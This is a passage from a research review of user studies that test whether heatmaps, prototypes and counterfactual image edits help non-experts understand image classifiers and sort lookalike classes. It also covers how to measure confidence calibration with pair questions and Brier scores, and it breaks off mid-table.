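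Standard automatic scores would not have identified the best method. One common score measures how far the class score drops when the pixels a heatmap ranks highest are removed. Colin and colleagues found that it poorly predicted how useful heatmaps were to people, and that some of the best-scoring heatmaps were among the least useful. A small pilot with participants is probably a better way to choose a method.

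No one seems to have used these leaves in a clustering study, so we can only infer what would happen. A heatmap that consistently highlighted the leaf's edge would at least show people what to compare, so purity would probably rise.

If the gain were as large as in the experiment, people would group about one more leaf in twelve correctly. The gain could be larger, because people without labels have more to learn. It could also disappear if they compared the edges but still didn't know which differences matter.

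### Foxes, where every heatmap failed

Colin and colleagues used the same procedure with photographs of red foxes and kit foxes, half of which the model had misclassified. People without explanations guessed the model's predictions correctly about 60% of the time, and no heatmap improved on that.

To find out why, the researchers cut out the patches that each heatmap marked as most important. They then compared the patches from the two classes using software that approximates human judgments of similarity. Similarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across the three scenarios, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted patches looked more alike. This supports the view that heatmaps fail when people need to know what matters about a region as well as where it is.

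The evidence has gaps. Integrated Gradients helped on leaves even though its similarity there was 0.41, as high as any method's on foxes. Three pairs of classes are also very few to support a general rule. Another possible explanation is that the model's mistakes on foxes followed no pattern that anyone could learn from 15 photographs. The husky and wolf photographs included just as many mistakes, but there the model relied on the snow.

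*Sparks of Explainability* considers two remedies, training models to rely on the features people use and showing people concepts instead of locations. The second has not solved the problem so far, since the concept method CRAFT did not help with the same two foxes. Heatmaps would probably not help people sort images from such similar classes either, except by leaking the labels. Before recruiting anyone, researchers could measure how similar the highlighted patches are and treat high similarity as a warning.

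### Accepting or rejecting a dog breed

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 lay people, about half on photographs of 120 dog breeds and the rest on everyday objects and animals. Participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Before each question they also saw a short definition of the predicted class and three typical photographs of it, so even the group without explanations had some help.

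Each of the other groups also saw one of four explanations. Two were heatmaps of the classifier's evidence, from Grad-CAM and from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the predicted class. A third heatmap, much like a placebo, outlined the most conspicuous object and did not depend on the classifier. The last explanation showed the three training photographs of the predicted breed that the classifier represented as most similar to the image being classified.

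The first two percentage columns in the table cover all the dog photographs. The last two exclude photographs that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35 | 61.7% | 11.4 | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 30 | 60.6% | 9.3 | 77.9% | 39.5% |
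| Extremal Perturbation | 31 | 56.7% | 10.6 | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Outline of the main object | 32 | 61.7% | 10.9 | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar photographs | 31 | 57.2% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 33.0% |

People were significantly less accurate with Extremal Perturbation or similar photographs than with no explanation. Grad-CAM made no significant difference. The outline left accuracy unchanged, so the presence of an overlay did not cause the drop. The two explanations that lowered accuracy also made people accept more labels, whether right or wrong.

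How much this hurts depends on how many labels are wrong. Nguyen and colleagues drew a third of their photographs from the classifier's correct predictions, a third from its mistakes and a third from altered images, which it also got wrong. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, better than any of the five groups. In ordinary use, most labels would be right. When the researchers reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to reflect this, people shown similar photographs reached 82.9%. The classifier alone, accepting any label above 50% confidence, reached 81.1%, and every other group did worse. So similar photographs can help people confirm correct labels, but they are bad for catching mistakes among dog breeds.

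On everyday objects and animals, the similar photographs were the best explanation, at 76.1% (standard deviation 5.9) against 72.4% (8.3) without any explanation. If the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake fairly obvious, but similar dog breeds and similar bees lack that visible contrast.

The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts, but only on the everyday images and without a group that saw no explanation. The six who saw similar photographs averaged 76.7% (standard deviation 3.0), and the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.0% (8.7). The Grad-CAM experts did no better than lay people who saw the same heatmaps, who averaged 72.6%, though five experts are too few for a firm comparison.

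Before each question, participants said whether they knew the breed, and they said they did for about 43% of the questions. In every group, their accuracy on breeds they said they knew was within 2.2 points of their accuracy on the others. Saying that you know a breed evidently doesn't mean that you can recognize it, so a clustering study that asks recruits whether they know monarchs and viceroys should also test them.

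### Why the leaves and the dogs differ

The two tasks gave people different opportunities to learn. Leaf participants studied 15 heatmaps for the same two families and could look for recurring features. Dog participants faced 120 possible breeds and usually judged each label from a single heatmap, without seeing one for the breed it might be confused with. A clustering task is closer to the leaf experiment in this respect, because all the heatmaps are on the screen together.

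Participants in the dog task also saw a proposed answer, and the explanation served as evidence for it. Those in the leaf task had no proposed answer during the tests, and people sorting unlabeled images wouldn't have one either.

Leaves and dogs also differ in their features, since veins and edges have definite locations, while the differences between similar breeds can be spread over the coat, head and build. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often covered a broad region of the dog's body without identifying any particular feature. This difference seems to matter a good deal, because heatmaps failed on the foxes even with the procedure that had worked for leaves.

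Heatmaps would probably add little if people had to sort dogs by breed. Showing similar photographs could raise purity against the model's predictions a lot, but mainly through label leakage, because participants could match those photographs and ignore the dogs they were asked to sort. These are inferences from a task that did not involve sorting.

### Otters, beavers and more foxes

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Colin and colleagues' procedure with concept explanations. Its method finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the model's prediction. It then blurs parts of the image until each feature switches off, and draws a box around the part responsible. The 465 participants who passed the screening studied 5, 10 and 15 images in successive sessions. Each participant saw boxes from VisionLogic or from one of two older methods, ACE and CRAFT,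 or was in a placebo or no-explanation group.

The leaf images were no longer available, so the researchers used otters and beavers instead. These were a poor substitute, because people without explanations were already right 84% of the time after the first session and 92% after the last. With VisionLogic, accuracy rose from 97% to 99% over the three sessions. People did significantly better with VisionLogic than with ACE or CRAFT, but not significantly better than with no explanation (p = 0.16, comparing groups of 18 and 22 people).

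The otter results also show that utility scores are hard to compare across scenarios with different baselines. VisionLogic scored 1.10 on otters, slightly below Saliency's 1.13 on leaves, but the otter baseline averaged 89%, so even perfect guesses would have scored only 1.12. People made 83% fewer mistakes on otters with VisionLogic than without explanations, compared with 39% fewer on leaves with Saliency.

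On huskies and wolves, VisionLogic scored 1.25, significantly better than every other condition. CRAFT scored 0.89, although its developers had measured 1.53 on the same kind of images. Geng and colleagues adapted the datasets and showed every method's explanations as boxes, and either change could have put CRAFT at a disadvantage. The large difference between the two CRAFT scores is a reason not to rely on a single experiment for any method.

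No method beat the baseline on foxes, though VisionLogic came close with 0.98. The baseline was between 84% and 89%, far above the 60% that Colin and colleagues recorded for the same two species, so the new photographs probably included fewer of the model's mistakes or more predictable ones. Across the two studies, nine explanation methods have failed on these foxes. The placebo didn't beat the baseline on any pair of classes, scoring 0.92 on huskies and wolves, 1.00 on otters and beavers, and 0.93 on foxes. It never scored above 1.02 in six comparisons across both studies, which is fairly good evidence that extra attention alone doesn't produce the gains.

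These results suggest avoiding pairs like otters and beavers in a clustering study, since many people could probably sort them well without help. With huskies and wolves, boxes around the snow would probably bring people's groups closer to the model's.

### Matching prototypes to birds

Prototypes can help people sort images only if people can match the prototypes to the images. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) tested this with prototypes made by an image generator instead of cropped from training photographs. Participants saw an image and two sets of prototypes, one from the classes the model favored and one from random classes, and chose the set that matched better. They were right 73% of the time on everyday images, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was lower on birds, which Borycki and colleagues attribute to how closely the species resemble each other. The test used only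 three images from each collection and had no condition without explanations.

The 73% is not directly comparable to the 57% for an earlier method from largely the same team, because the tasks were different. In *EPIC* (2025), participants chose between explanations for the model's two most likely classes, which is considerably harder than ruling out a random class. Birds were not always harder than everyday images. With EPIC's own prototypes, 60 people per collection were right 56.8% of the time on everyday images and 55.0% on birds. With another method, InfoDisent, the figures were 59.3% and 64.7%.

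*EPIC* compares several methods on birds and reports accuracies from 51.5% for ProtoPNet to 67.9% for the best method. At those rates, someone who used prototypes to assign each of twelve birds to one of two species would get six to eight right. Random sorting into two groups of six already gives an average purity of 0.61, so prototypes used in this way would help little. Much higher purity in a clustering study with prototypes would probably indicate label leakage.

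## Edited and highlighted images that teach small differences

An ordinary heatmap shows why a model chose one class, but people who can't tell two classes apart need to know what one has that the other lacks. Several research groups have tried to show this with edited or highlighted images and then tested what people learned. Most gave participants the class names during study, so they were testing teaching rather than clustering. But many of the classes were as unfamiliar as a clustering study requires, and in most of the teaching experiments the test images had no explanations, so explanations couldn't give away the labels during the test.

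### Turning a monarch into a viceroy

Chiquier and colleagues edit a butterfly photograph by shifting its list of numbers c along the difference between the two species' averages. Their image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps. Changing the list alone would produce some other butterfly, so the researchers first work backward from the photograph to find noise that would reproduce it, then run the steps again with the same noise and the shifted list. Reusing the noise preserves the pose and background fairly well, while the new list moves the details toward the other species. Skipping some early steps keeps the result closer to the original. To find the smallest edit that works, they try up to ten strengths, weakest first, and stop when the prediction from a panel of three classifiers changes.

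The user study had three groups of ten student volunteers who knew nothing about the images. One group spent three minutes with a folder of labeled butterfly photographs. The other two spent one minute with the folder and two minutes watching videos of butterflies changing species, one minute in each direction. One of these groups saw edits made by the new method, DIFFusion, and the other saw edits made by the best rival method. Everyone then labeled 50 real photographs without help. The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated images of gas swirling around black holes under two magnetic conditions. The table shows mean accuracy, with standard deviations in parentheses.

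| Studied | Butterflies | Black holes |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 61.6% (22.8) | 78.6% (13.7) |
| Labeled images and rival edits | 62.8% (16.8) | 77.2% (11.5) |
| Labeled images and DIFFusion edits | 87.8% (10.4) | 90.8% (4.8) |

The gains over labeled images alone were statistically significant for both butterflies (p = 0.004) and black holes (p = 0.016), despite the small groups. The comparison with the rival edits is more informative because both groups watched the same kind of video for the same time, so novelty and movement can't explain the result. The rival method also changed the classifiers' answer on every test butterfly, yet people learned nothing measurable from its edits. Evidently, an edit can change a classifier's answer without showing people the difference. In the examples that Chiquier and colleagues show, the rival method left out the line across the viceroy's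 wing.

The gain in a clustering study might be smaller than 26 points. Guessing on 50 two-way questions gives an average score of 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points, but the scores of people who studied only labeled butterflies varied three times as much. Some of them probably scored well below half, which happens when someone sees the difference but swaps the names. That person would fail a labeling test but succeed in a clustering study, where the groups have no names.

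An edit can also exaggerate an image's own class instead of moving it to another. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, look for the small change δ to an image x that maximizes

L_own(x + δ) − average of L_other(x + δ)

where L is a classifier's score for a class and the researchers cap the size of δ. They use a classifier trained to resist tiny deceptive changes, because its edits tend to look meaningful to people. On one species of moth, for example, the wing spots grow larger.

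Participants learned four moth species under random Greek names, with feedback on 128 training images and none on 40 unedited test images. The training images exaggerated the differences between species, most strongly at the start and not at all by the end. People trained on these images got 58% of the test images right, compared with 47% for people trained on ordinary photographs and 25% for guessing. On four kinds of skin lesion, accuracy was 45% with exaggerated images and 38% with ordinary ones. Shuffling the training images, so that the strongest edits no longer came first, reduced accuracy to 53% on moths and 39% on lesions. Much of the benefit seems to come from seeing easy examples first.

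### Highlights as feedback

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) tested a simpler version of the idea. Learners on Mechanical Turk saw 20 images one at a time and guessed the class of each. Some then saw only the correct name, while others also saw a heatmap of the regions that supported it, alternating with the plain image every half second. All learners then classified 20 new images without feedback. About 40 people took part in each combination of images and teaching method.

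Some groups saw randomly chosen images, and others saw a sequence that an algorithm had picked. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test.

| Images | Random, names only | Random, names and heatmaps | Picked, names only | Picked, names and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Three kinds of retinal scan | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
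| Three Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

The two columns for random images give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the heatmaps. Heatmaps added about 12 points for scans and characters but only 2 for butterflies. The two columns for picked images also differ in how the images were chosen, because the algorithm used with heatmaps also favored typical images with compact heatmaps. That algorithm failed on the Chinese characters, apparently because it chose a very unusual example as the fourth image and most learners got it wrong. When the researchers rebuilt it using people's judgments of similarity, accuracy rose to 65.4%.

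The retinal scans all have the same orientation and no distracting background, so a bright patch falls on comparable tissue each time, whereas the butterflies appear at every angle. The heatmaps may also have highlighted features that don't distinguish similar species. Two of the five species were easy to recognize, but many learners were still confusing the other three (monarch, viceroy and queen) at the end. A heatmap of all the features that identify a monarch can include the orange wings, which don't help rule out a viceroy.

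Later researchers highlighted differences between two classes instead. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) pairs a region of one bird photograph with a region of another, chosen so that changing the first region to match the second would make the first bird look more like the second species. People learned to tell the birds apart better with these pairs than with example photographs alone. The study had 26 participants, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which found only a handful of user tests of counterfactual explanations for images.

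*SCOUT* (2020) improved the test by hiding everything outside the highlighted regions from learners. Before training, every participant answered "Don't know" to all the questions about two bird species. After studying ten pairs of birds, participants scored 95% with the contrasting regions, 77% with whole images and 60% with random regions. The 18-point advantage over whole images suggests that hiding most of a bird can help people learn if the part that differs stays visible. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports that people learned bird species better when the paired regions showed the same part of each bird, such as the head.

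### Which heatmap belongs to which name?

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to clustering. Participants saw a photograph, two class names that the model often confused, such as cello and violin, and a heatmap for each name. They guessed which heatmap belonged to which name, saw the answer on the next page, and went on to another example of the same pair. After this training, they matched heatmaps to names for new photographs without being told the answers.

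To match heatmaps, a participant has to notice what those for one class have in common across several photographs, as in clustering. Unlike in clustering, participants knew the class names, received feedback during training and matched heatmaps instead of sorting photographs. They also knew what cellos and violins look like, because the researchers had removed unfamiliar classes.

Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of heatmap. The simplest explains each class separately. Their own method first finds the region that supports both confusable classes against everything else in the picture, and then computes, at each point in that region,

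contrast for class A = max(0, H_A − H_B)

where H_A and H_B are the ordinary heatmap values for the two classes. Suppose that a butterfly's body scores 0.7 for both monarch and viceroy, while the line on its hind wing scores 0.2 for monarch and 0.8 for viceroy. The ordinary viceroy heatmap highlights the body almost as strongly as the line. In the contrastive heatmap, the body drops to 0 and the line keeps a value of 0.6. The third kind of heatmap, which follows the approach in *SCOUT*, contrasts each class with all the model's other leading guesses at once.

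The 120 participants were 60 postgraduates who had trained image classifiers and 60 first-year students who had not. Each person used one kind of heatmap.

| Heatmaps | Accuracy, postgraduates | Accuracy, first-years | Confidence (1–5), postgraduates | Confidence (1–5), first-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each class separately | 45% | 40% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Each class against all others | 57% | 51% | 2.6 | 2.8 |
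| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the separate heatmaps were useless, and the first-years scored somewhat below chance with them. The two-stage heatmaps helped both groups a great deal, and people didn't need experience with classifiers to benefit.

However, participants could have succeeded without understanding the objects. The contrastive heatmap for a cello highlights the bottom of its body, and the one for a violin highlights the middle of the strings. Someone could match them correctly just by learning that "the lower patch is the cello." In a clustering study, the same shortcut would be label leakage. The result shows that people can easily tell contrastive heatmaps apart, but not that they had learned the difference between the classes.

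### Chest X-rays with a slider

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested edited images on a task where the relevant feature is a texture. Their classifier separated X-rays of healthy lungs from X-rays with the cloudy areas that indicate pneumonia. The 118 participants, only eight of whom had health care experience, predicted the classifier's answer for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified. Each participant had a slider that gradually turned the X-ray into either an edited version with the opposite diagnosis or one overlaid with a heatmap (LIME or LRP). After each prediction, they learned the classifier's answer.

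People with the edited images predicted the classifier's output much better than people with either heatmap, by about 1.5 standard deviations. They also gave better descriptions of what the classifier was responding to. The researchers awarded points for mentioning cloudiness or clarity, and people with the edited images scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than those with LRP and 0.66 higher than those with LIME. People with heatmaps often named organs or regions instead, such as the spine or the abdomen. Healthy and infected lungs differ in the same places, so people could learn little from a map of those places.

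Participants were also more satisfied with the edited images, by 0.70 standard deviations compared with LRP and 0.64 compared with LIME. Satisfaction should be considered separately from understanding, because people's ratings don't always match how well they understand the classifier. Participants trusted it about as much with LIME as with the edited images, although they understood it much less well with LIME.

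The large gain in prediction probably includes some label leakage. If moving the slider clears the lungs, the classifier must have predicted pneumonia, and people could learn this rule from the feedback after each X-ray. The written descriptions are better evidence, because people couldn't describe cloudiness just from knowing the direction of the edit. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps helped a little, had no effect or did harm.

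The same group added a no-explanation baseline in a later experiment, *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024), in which 131 people predicted whether a classifier would call a shoe an ankle boot or a sneaker. The published effect sizes imply that counterfactual images alone improved accuracy by roughly 0.3 standard deviations over no explanation, which was too small to be statistically significant with 33 people per group. "Alterfactual" images, which change a shoe as much as possible without changing the classifier's answer, raised accuracy by 0.79 standard deviations over the baseline, and showing both kinds raised it by 0.97. Satisfaction was almost identical in the three groups with explanations, at 3.54 to 3.65.

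Boots and sneakers are familiar, so people had less to learn from counterfactual images here than with X-rays. The success of the alterfactual images is relevant to clustering because people who sort unfamiliar images tend to split a class over harmless variations. An image showing that a monarch can be paler or more ragged might prevent that mistake.

### Why differences are easier to learn from

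The strongest evidence for a class is often a feature that its closest lookalike shares. Orange and black wings distinguish a monarch from most other objects in a photograph collection, but not from a viceroy. An explanation that compares the two classes leaves out the features they share, so a non-expert has much less to search through.

Two photographs of different butterfly species also differ in pose, lighting, background and wear, and a beginner doesn't know which differences to ignore. Unlike highlighting, editing a photograph to show the other species keeps most of these constant. The edited pair also shows what the feature looks like in both classes, which a highlighted region can't.

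This account fits most of the results, but the experiments used different images and tasks, and nobody has compared all these explanations on the same people. The advantage also depends on the baseline, since counterfactual images of the invented animals barely outperformed a grid of sorted images. I expect the benefit in a clustering study to be largest for pairs like monarchs and viceroys, where the difference is small, visible and consistent, and ordinary photographs give people little help.

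### When the edit shows the wrong difference

An edit can change a model's answer without showing anything that separates the real classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with a classifier of smiling faces. A true counterfactual changes the mouth, while a false one leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark on the photograph more visible, which suggests that the classifier has learned to rely on watermarks. Other edits change the answer through differences too slight for people to notice, so people learn nothing from them.

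Edits based on class averages have a similar weakness. When Chiquier and colleagues edited images of squirreltail, a grass that grows in dry places, to look like Canada wild rye, which grows in wetter ones, the edits changed the background more than the plant. Someone who studied them might learn to recognize the habitats instead of the grasses. Talbot and colleagues warn that exaggerating an image of a melanoma could make it look more like melanoma on pale skin, because most of the images in their collection show pale skin. Strong exaggeration also made benign moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary.

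The watermark edit teaches nothing about smiles, but it still explains the classifier well, as heatmaps of the snow did with the huskies and wolves. An edit may also look right to a doctor but explain little about a particular model. Mertes and colleagues found that a generator trained only to turn one real class of X-ray into the other changed their classifier's answer 38% of the time, compared with 95% when they also trained it on the classifier's decisions.

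Scoring people's groups against both reference partitions reveals part of the problem, but only if the false cue and the true class disagree in some images. If every squirreltail in the test grows in dry ground, people who learned to sort by habitat will score well on both. A study of these grasses would need some photographs of squirreltail in wet places and some of wild rye in dry ones. Adding more classifiers trained on the same photographs wouldn't help, since they could all have learned the same habitat cue.

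Researchers can also check the edits before recruiting participants. They can list what visibly changes in a random sample of edits, then count how often each feature appears in real photographs of each species. A line that appears on 46 of 50 viceroys and 2 of 50 monarchs separates the species, even if the model doesn't use it. Researchers can test whether the model uses the line by adding it to monarch photographs by hand, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the predictions change.

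For medical images, experts can do some of this checking. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* (2025), eye specialists could hardly distinguish edited retinal images from real ones, and the researchers concluded that the edits contained clinically meaningful information. The second finding matters more here because a realistic edit could still change only the background.

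## Hotel rooms and scorecards: whether confidence tracks accuracy

An explanation that teaches people nothing can still make them feel sure of their answers. Researchers can check for this by asking participants how confident they are and comparing their ratings with how often they are right. The match between the two is called confidence calibration. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right only 60% of the time is overconfident. The studies that collected such ratings used tasks other than sorting, and most of them asked about confidence in ways that only partly measure calibration.

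### Finding the right hotel

TraffickCam is a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying the hotel rooms in photographs, such as those in online advertisements. An analyst submits a photograph, and the program lists the most similar ones in its database. Rooms in different hotels can look almost identical, so a person has to check the results. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, gave this job to 54 people from a college campus, none of them expert image analysts. Some also had a button beside each result that showed a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to its similarity to the photograph they were trying to identify.

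Everyone did the same two easy and two hard searches, with no time limit. For each search, they submitted a ranked list of hotels and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They scored 1 if the correct hotel was first on their list, 1/2 if it was second, and so on, or 0 if it was missing.

| Average per search | Easy, no heatmaps | Easy, heatmaps | Hard, no heatmaps | Hard, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
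| Score | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time (seconds) | 98 | 119 | 162 | 180 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.29 | 4.36 | 3.28 | 3.03 |

The heatmaps made no significant difference to score, time or confidence. Both groups were about a point less confident on the hard searches, where they also scored much lower.

The comparison covers only 26 people without heatmaps and 19 with them. Wazzan and colleagues excluded two people who had skipped most of the searches, and seven who had the heatmap button but never used it. People who ignore an optional explanation may differ from those who use it, so after excluding them the two groups were no longer strictly random.

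The researchers also divided participants by AI literacy, which they judged from a short written answer about how reverse image search works. On the hard searches, the 21 people with high literacy had a median score of 1.0 with or without heatmaps, but their median confidence was 3 with heatmaps and 4 without (p = 0.03). The 24 people with low literacy had a median confidence of 3 either way. Their median score was 0.75 with heatmaps and 0.37 without, but this difference was far from significant (p = 0.84).

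The p-value overstates the evidence for the drop in confidence. The test counts how often a person from one group gives a higher rating than a person from the other, so with groups of 11 and 10 its statistic cannot exceed 110. The published value is 288.5, so the analysis must have treated each person's two hard searches as if they came from different people.

If the drop is real, it has at least two possible explanations. Wazzan and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps interfered with strategies that already worked and made people second-guess themselves. But a heatmap can also give good reasons for doubt. In one of their examples, it highlights the decorative scarves on two hotel beds, but a closer look shows that their stripes differ. Someone who notices this learns that the program's match rests on a superficial resemblance. Three of the ten high-literacy people with heatmaps said they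 used them to confirm their first impressions, so some were at least using them as a check.

Deciding whether two photographs show the same hotel is much like deciding whether two butterflies belong in the same group. But the participants started from the program's ranking, which people sorting unlabeled images would not see. They also rated their confidence in a whole search, not in each pair of photographs.

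### Predicting a classifier from its scorecard

Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, tested an explanation that gives people an explicit rule. Their method divides an image into colored regions and awards points for each kind of region that covers enough of the image. If the total reaches a threshold, the scorecard predicts that the classifier will answer "yes." On the scorecard for beagles, for example, one kind of region is worth 5 points, four others are worth 2 each, and the threshold is 6. An image can reach it with the 5-point region and any other, or with three of the 2-point regions.

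Thirty people used scorecards for three classifiers, which detected prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. The researchers did not name these categories, so participants had to rely on the images and the rule, somewhat as they would in a clustering study. For each classifier, they studied the scorecard with six solved examples, then predicted the classifier's answers for eight new photographs. The answers were "yes" for half of the 24 new photographs and "no" for the rest.

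Participants agreed with the classifiers on 60.4% of the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing and 87.5% for someone who applied the scorecards perfectly. They were right about 79.3% of the photographs that showed the target category, but only 45.6% of those that showed a different object of the same general kind, such as another animal.

The scorecard gave the wrong answer, "yes," on three photographs, and 70% of participants' answers on those photographs were also "yes." Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that people followed the scorecard. That may be right, but participants said "yes" to 64.9% of all the photographs, and these three were chosen from images that resembled the target. People who ignored the points and looked for a resemblance to the solved examples could have given the same answers.

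At the end, participants rated how sure they were of their answers overall, from 1 (mostly guessing) to 5 (very sure). The average was 2.67, so they weren't very confident. People who were surer were not noticeably more accurate. The correlation between confidence and agreement with the classifiers was 0.07 (p = 0.73), but with only 30 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. The study also had no group without a scorecard, so it can't show whether the scorecards changed accuracy or confidence.

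A single rating at the end has a more basic limitation. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that it can't separate a person's general tendency to feel sure from their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A modest person and a person with no insight may both give a 2. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of how well people detect faked videos, has the same limitation. Participants' confidence was higher than their accuracy, but they rated it only after each collection of videos, so the ratings couldn't show whether they were surer of their correct answers.

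### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In the agreement task, participants saw each prediction with an explanation and rated the prediction from 1 (confident that it is wrong) to 4 (confident that it is right). Across the four explanation methods, participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions.

The explanations did little to help people separate correct predictions from wrong ones. With Grad-CAM heatmaps on birds, participants gave correct predictions an average rating of 2.9 and wrong ones 2.8. ProtoPNet's matched patches helped more, with averages of 3.0 and 2.4, but people still accepted more than half of its wrong predictions.

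In the distinction task, with four explained predictions to choose from, participants chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM on birds, they did so 71.2% of the time when the classifier's top prediction was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. The heatmap for the true species evidently didn't stand out unless the classifier favored that species.

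Participants also overestimated how well they understood the methods. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, they rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said the opposite.

Ratings did track accuracy better in another version of the agreement task, where participants saw three example photographs of the predicted class along with the heatmap. The researchers tried this with Grad-CAM and with BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image regions, on both birds and everyday images. In all four comparisons, the average rating of correct predictions rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points, while the rating of wrong ones stayed the same or fell by 0.1. This doesn't show that the heatmaps contributed anything, because the researchers didn't test the example photographs alone.

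### Putting numbers on calibration

To measure calibration properly, researchers need confidence as a probability, and they need it for each answer. Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, asked people which of two circles contained more dots and had them rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because someone who guesses between two options is right half the time. Overconfidence is then

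overconfidence = mean confidence − share of answers that are right

and a negative value means underconfidence.

This difference can be zero even when the individual ratings are poor, since too much confidence in some answers can cancel out too little in others. The Brier score avoids the problem by comparing each rating with its own answer. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for weather forecasts. For N answers, it is

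Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Saying 50% every time gives 0.25, whatever the answers.

Fleming and Lau describe a person who is right 60% of the time and states 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person has perfect resolution, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but is far too sure of the wrong ones. Their Brier score is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.26. Someone equally accurate who said 60% every time would have no resolution but would score slightly better, at 0.24. Researchers should therefore report overconfidence and resolution alongside the Brier score.

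Participants may need a reason to report their confidence honestly. Fleming and colleagues paid their participants under a rule that made honesty the best strategy. If a person's true chance of being right is s and they state p, their expected reward is 2ps − p², which is highest when p = s. If the true chance is 0.60, stating 0.60 earns 0.36 points on average and stating 0.80 earns 0.32.

### Why clustering needs questions about pairs

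These formulas require every answer to be right or wrong, but an image in an unnamed group is neither until researchers match the groups to classes. Suppose someone sorts six monarchs and six viceroys into two groups, each with three of each species. Six images are right if the researchers match the first group to monarchs, and the other six are right if they match it to viceroys. A participant who was very sure about one butterfly would therefore seem justified under one matching and overconfident under the other.

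Asking about pairs solves this problem. After participants sort the images, researchers show them two of the butterflies and ask, "Do these belong in the same group, and how sure are you?" The answer is right if it agrees with the reference partition, so researchers can score it without naming the groups.

Suppose that a participant answers this question for ten pairs. They are 90% sure about five of them and get four right, and 70% sure about the other five and get two right. Their mean confidence is 0.80 and their pair accuracy is 0.60, so their overconfidence is 0.20. The Brier score is

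(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.25

which is what they would have scored by saying 50% every time. They do have some resolution, because they were surer about the pairs they more often got right, but their overconfidence cancels out the benefit.

Non-experts can rate their own confidence reasonably well. Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, had students judge whether pairs of fingerprints matched and rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. When students answered "match," their mean confidence was within one percentage point of their accuracy. The Brier score would still have penalized many of these ratings, because "match" answers given with more than 90% confidence were right only 75.3% of the time.

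Other students compared each print with four candidates instead of one, and they were overconfident by 28 points when they answered "match". Rath and colleagues relate this to the hard–easy effect, people's tendency to become more overconfident as a task gets harder. People sorting lookalike butterflies without help will therefore probably be overconfident, and a good explanation could correct this.

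With twelve images in four classes of three, 54 of the 66 possible pairs come from different classes, so someone who always answers "different" is right 82% of the time. Rath and colleagues used equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so guessing is right half the time on average. Using each image in only one pair also helps, because misunderstanding one butterfly could otherwise lead to several wrong answers.

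Researchers also shouldn't compare confidence in single images with accuracy on pairs. With two classes, someone who has an 83% chance of placing each butterfly correctly will judge a pair correctly only about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17², assuming the errors are independent). If that person reported 83% confidence in each butterfly, they would look overconfident when the researchers scored pairs.

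As with the sorting itself, the question should say whether it is about the species or about how the computer would group the butterflies.

### What a change in confidence means

The table below continues the example of the ten pairs. The participant gets the same six right in every row, and only the stated confidence changes.

| Condition | Confidence, first five and last five pairs | Mean confidence | Pair accuracy | Overconfidence | Brier score |
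|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 90%, 70% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
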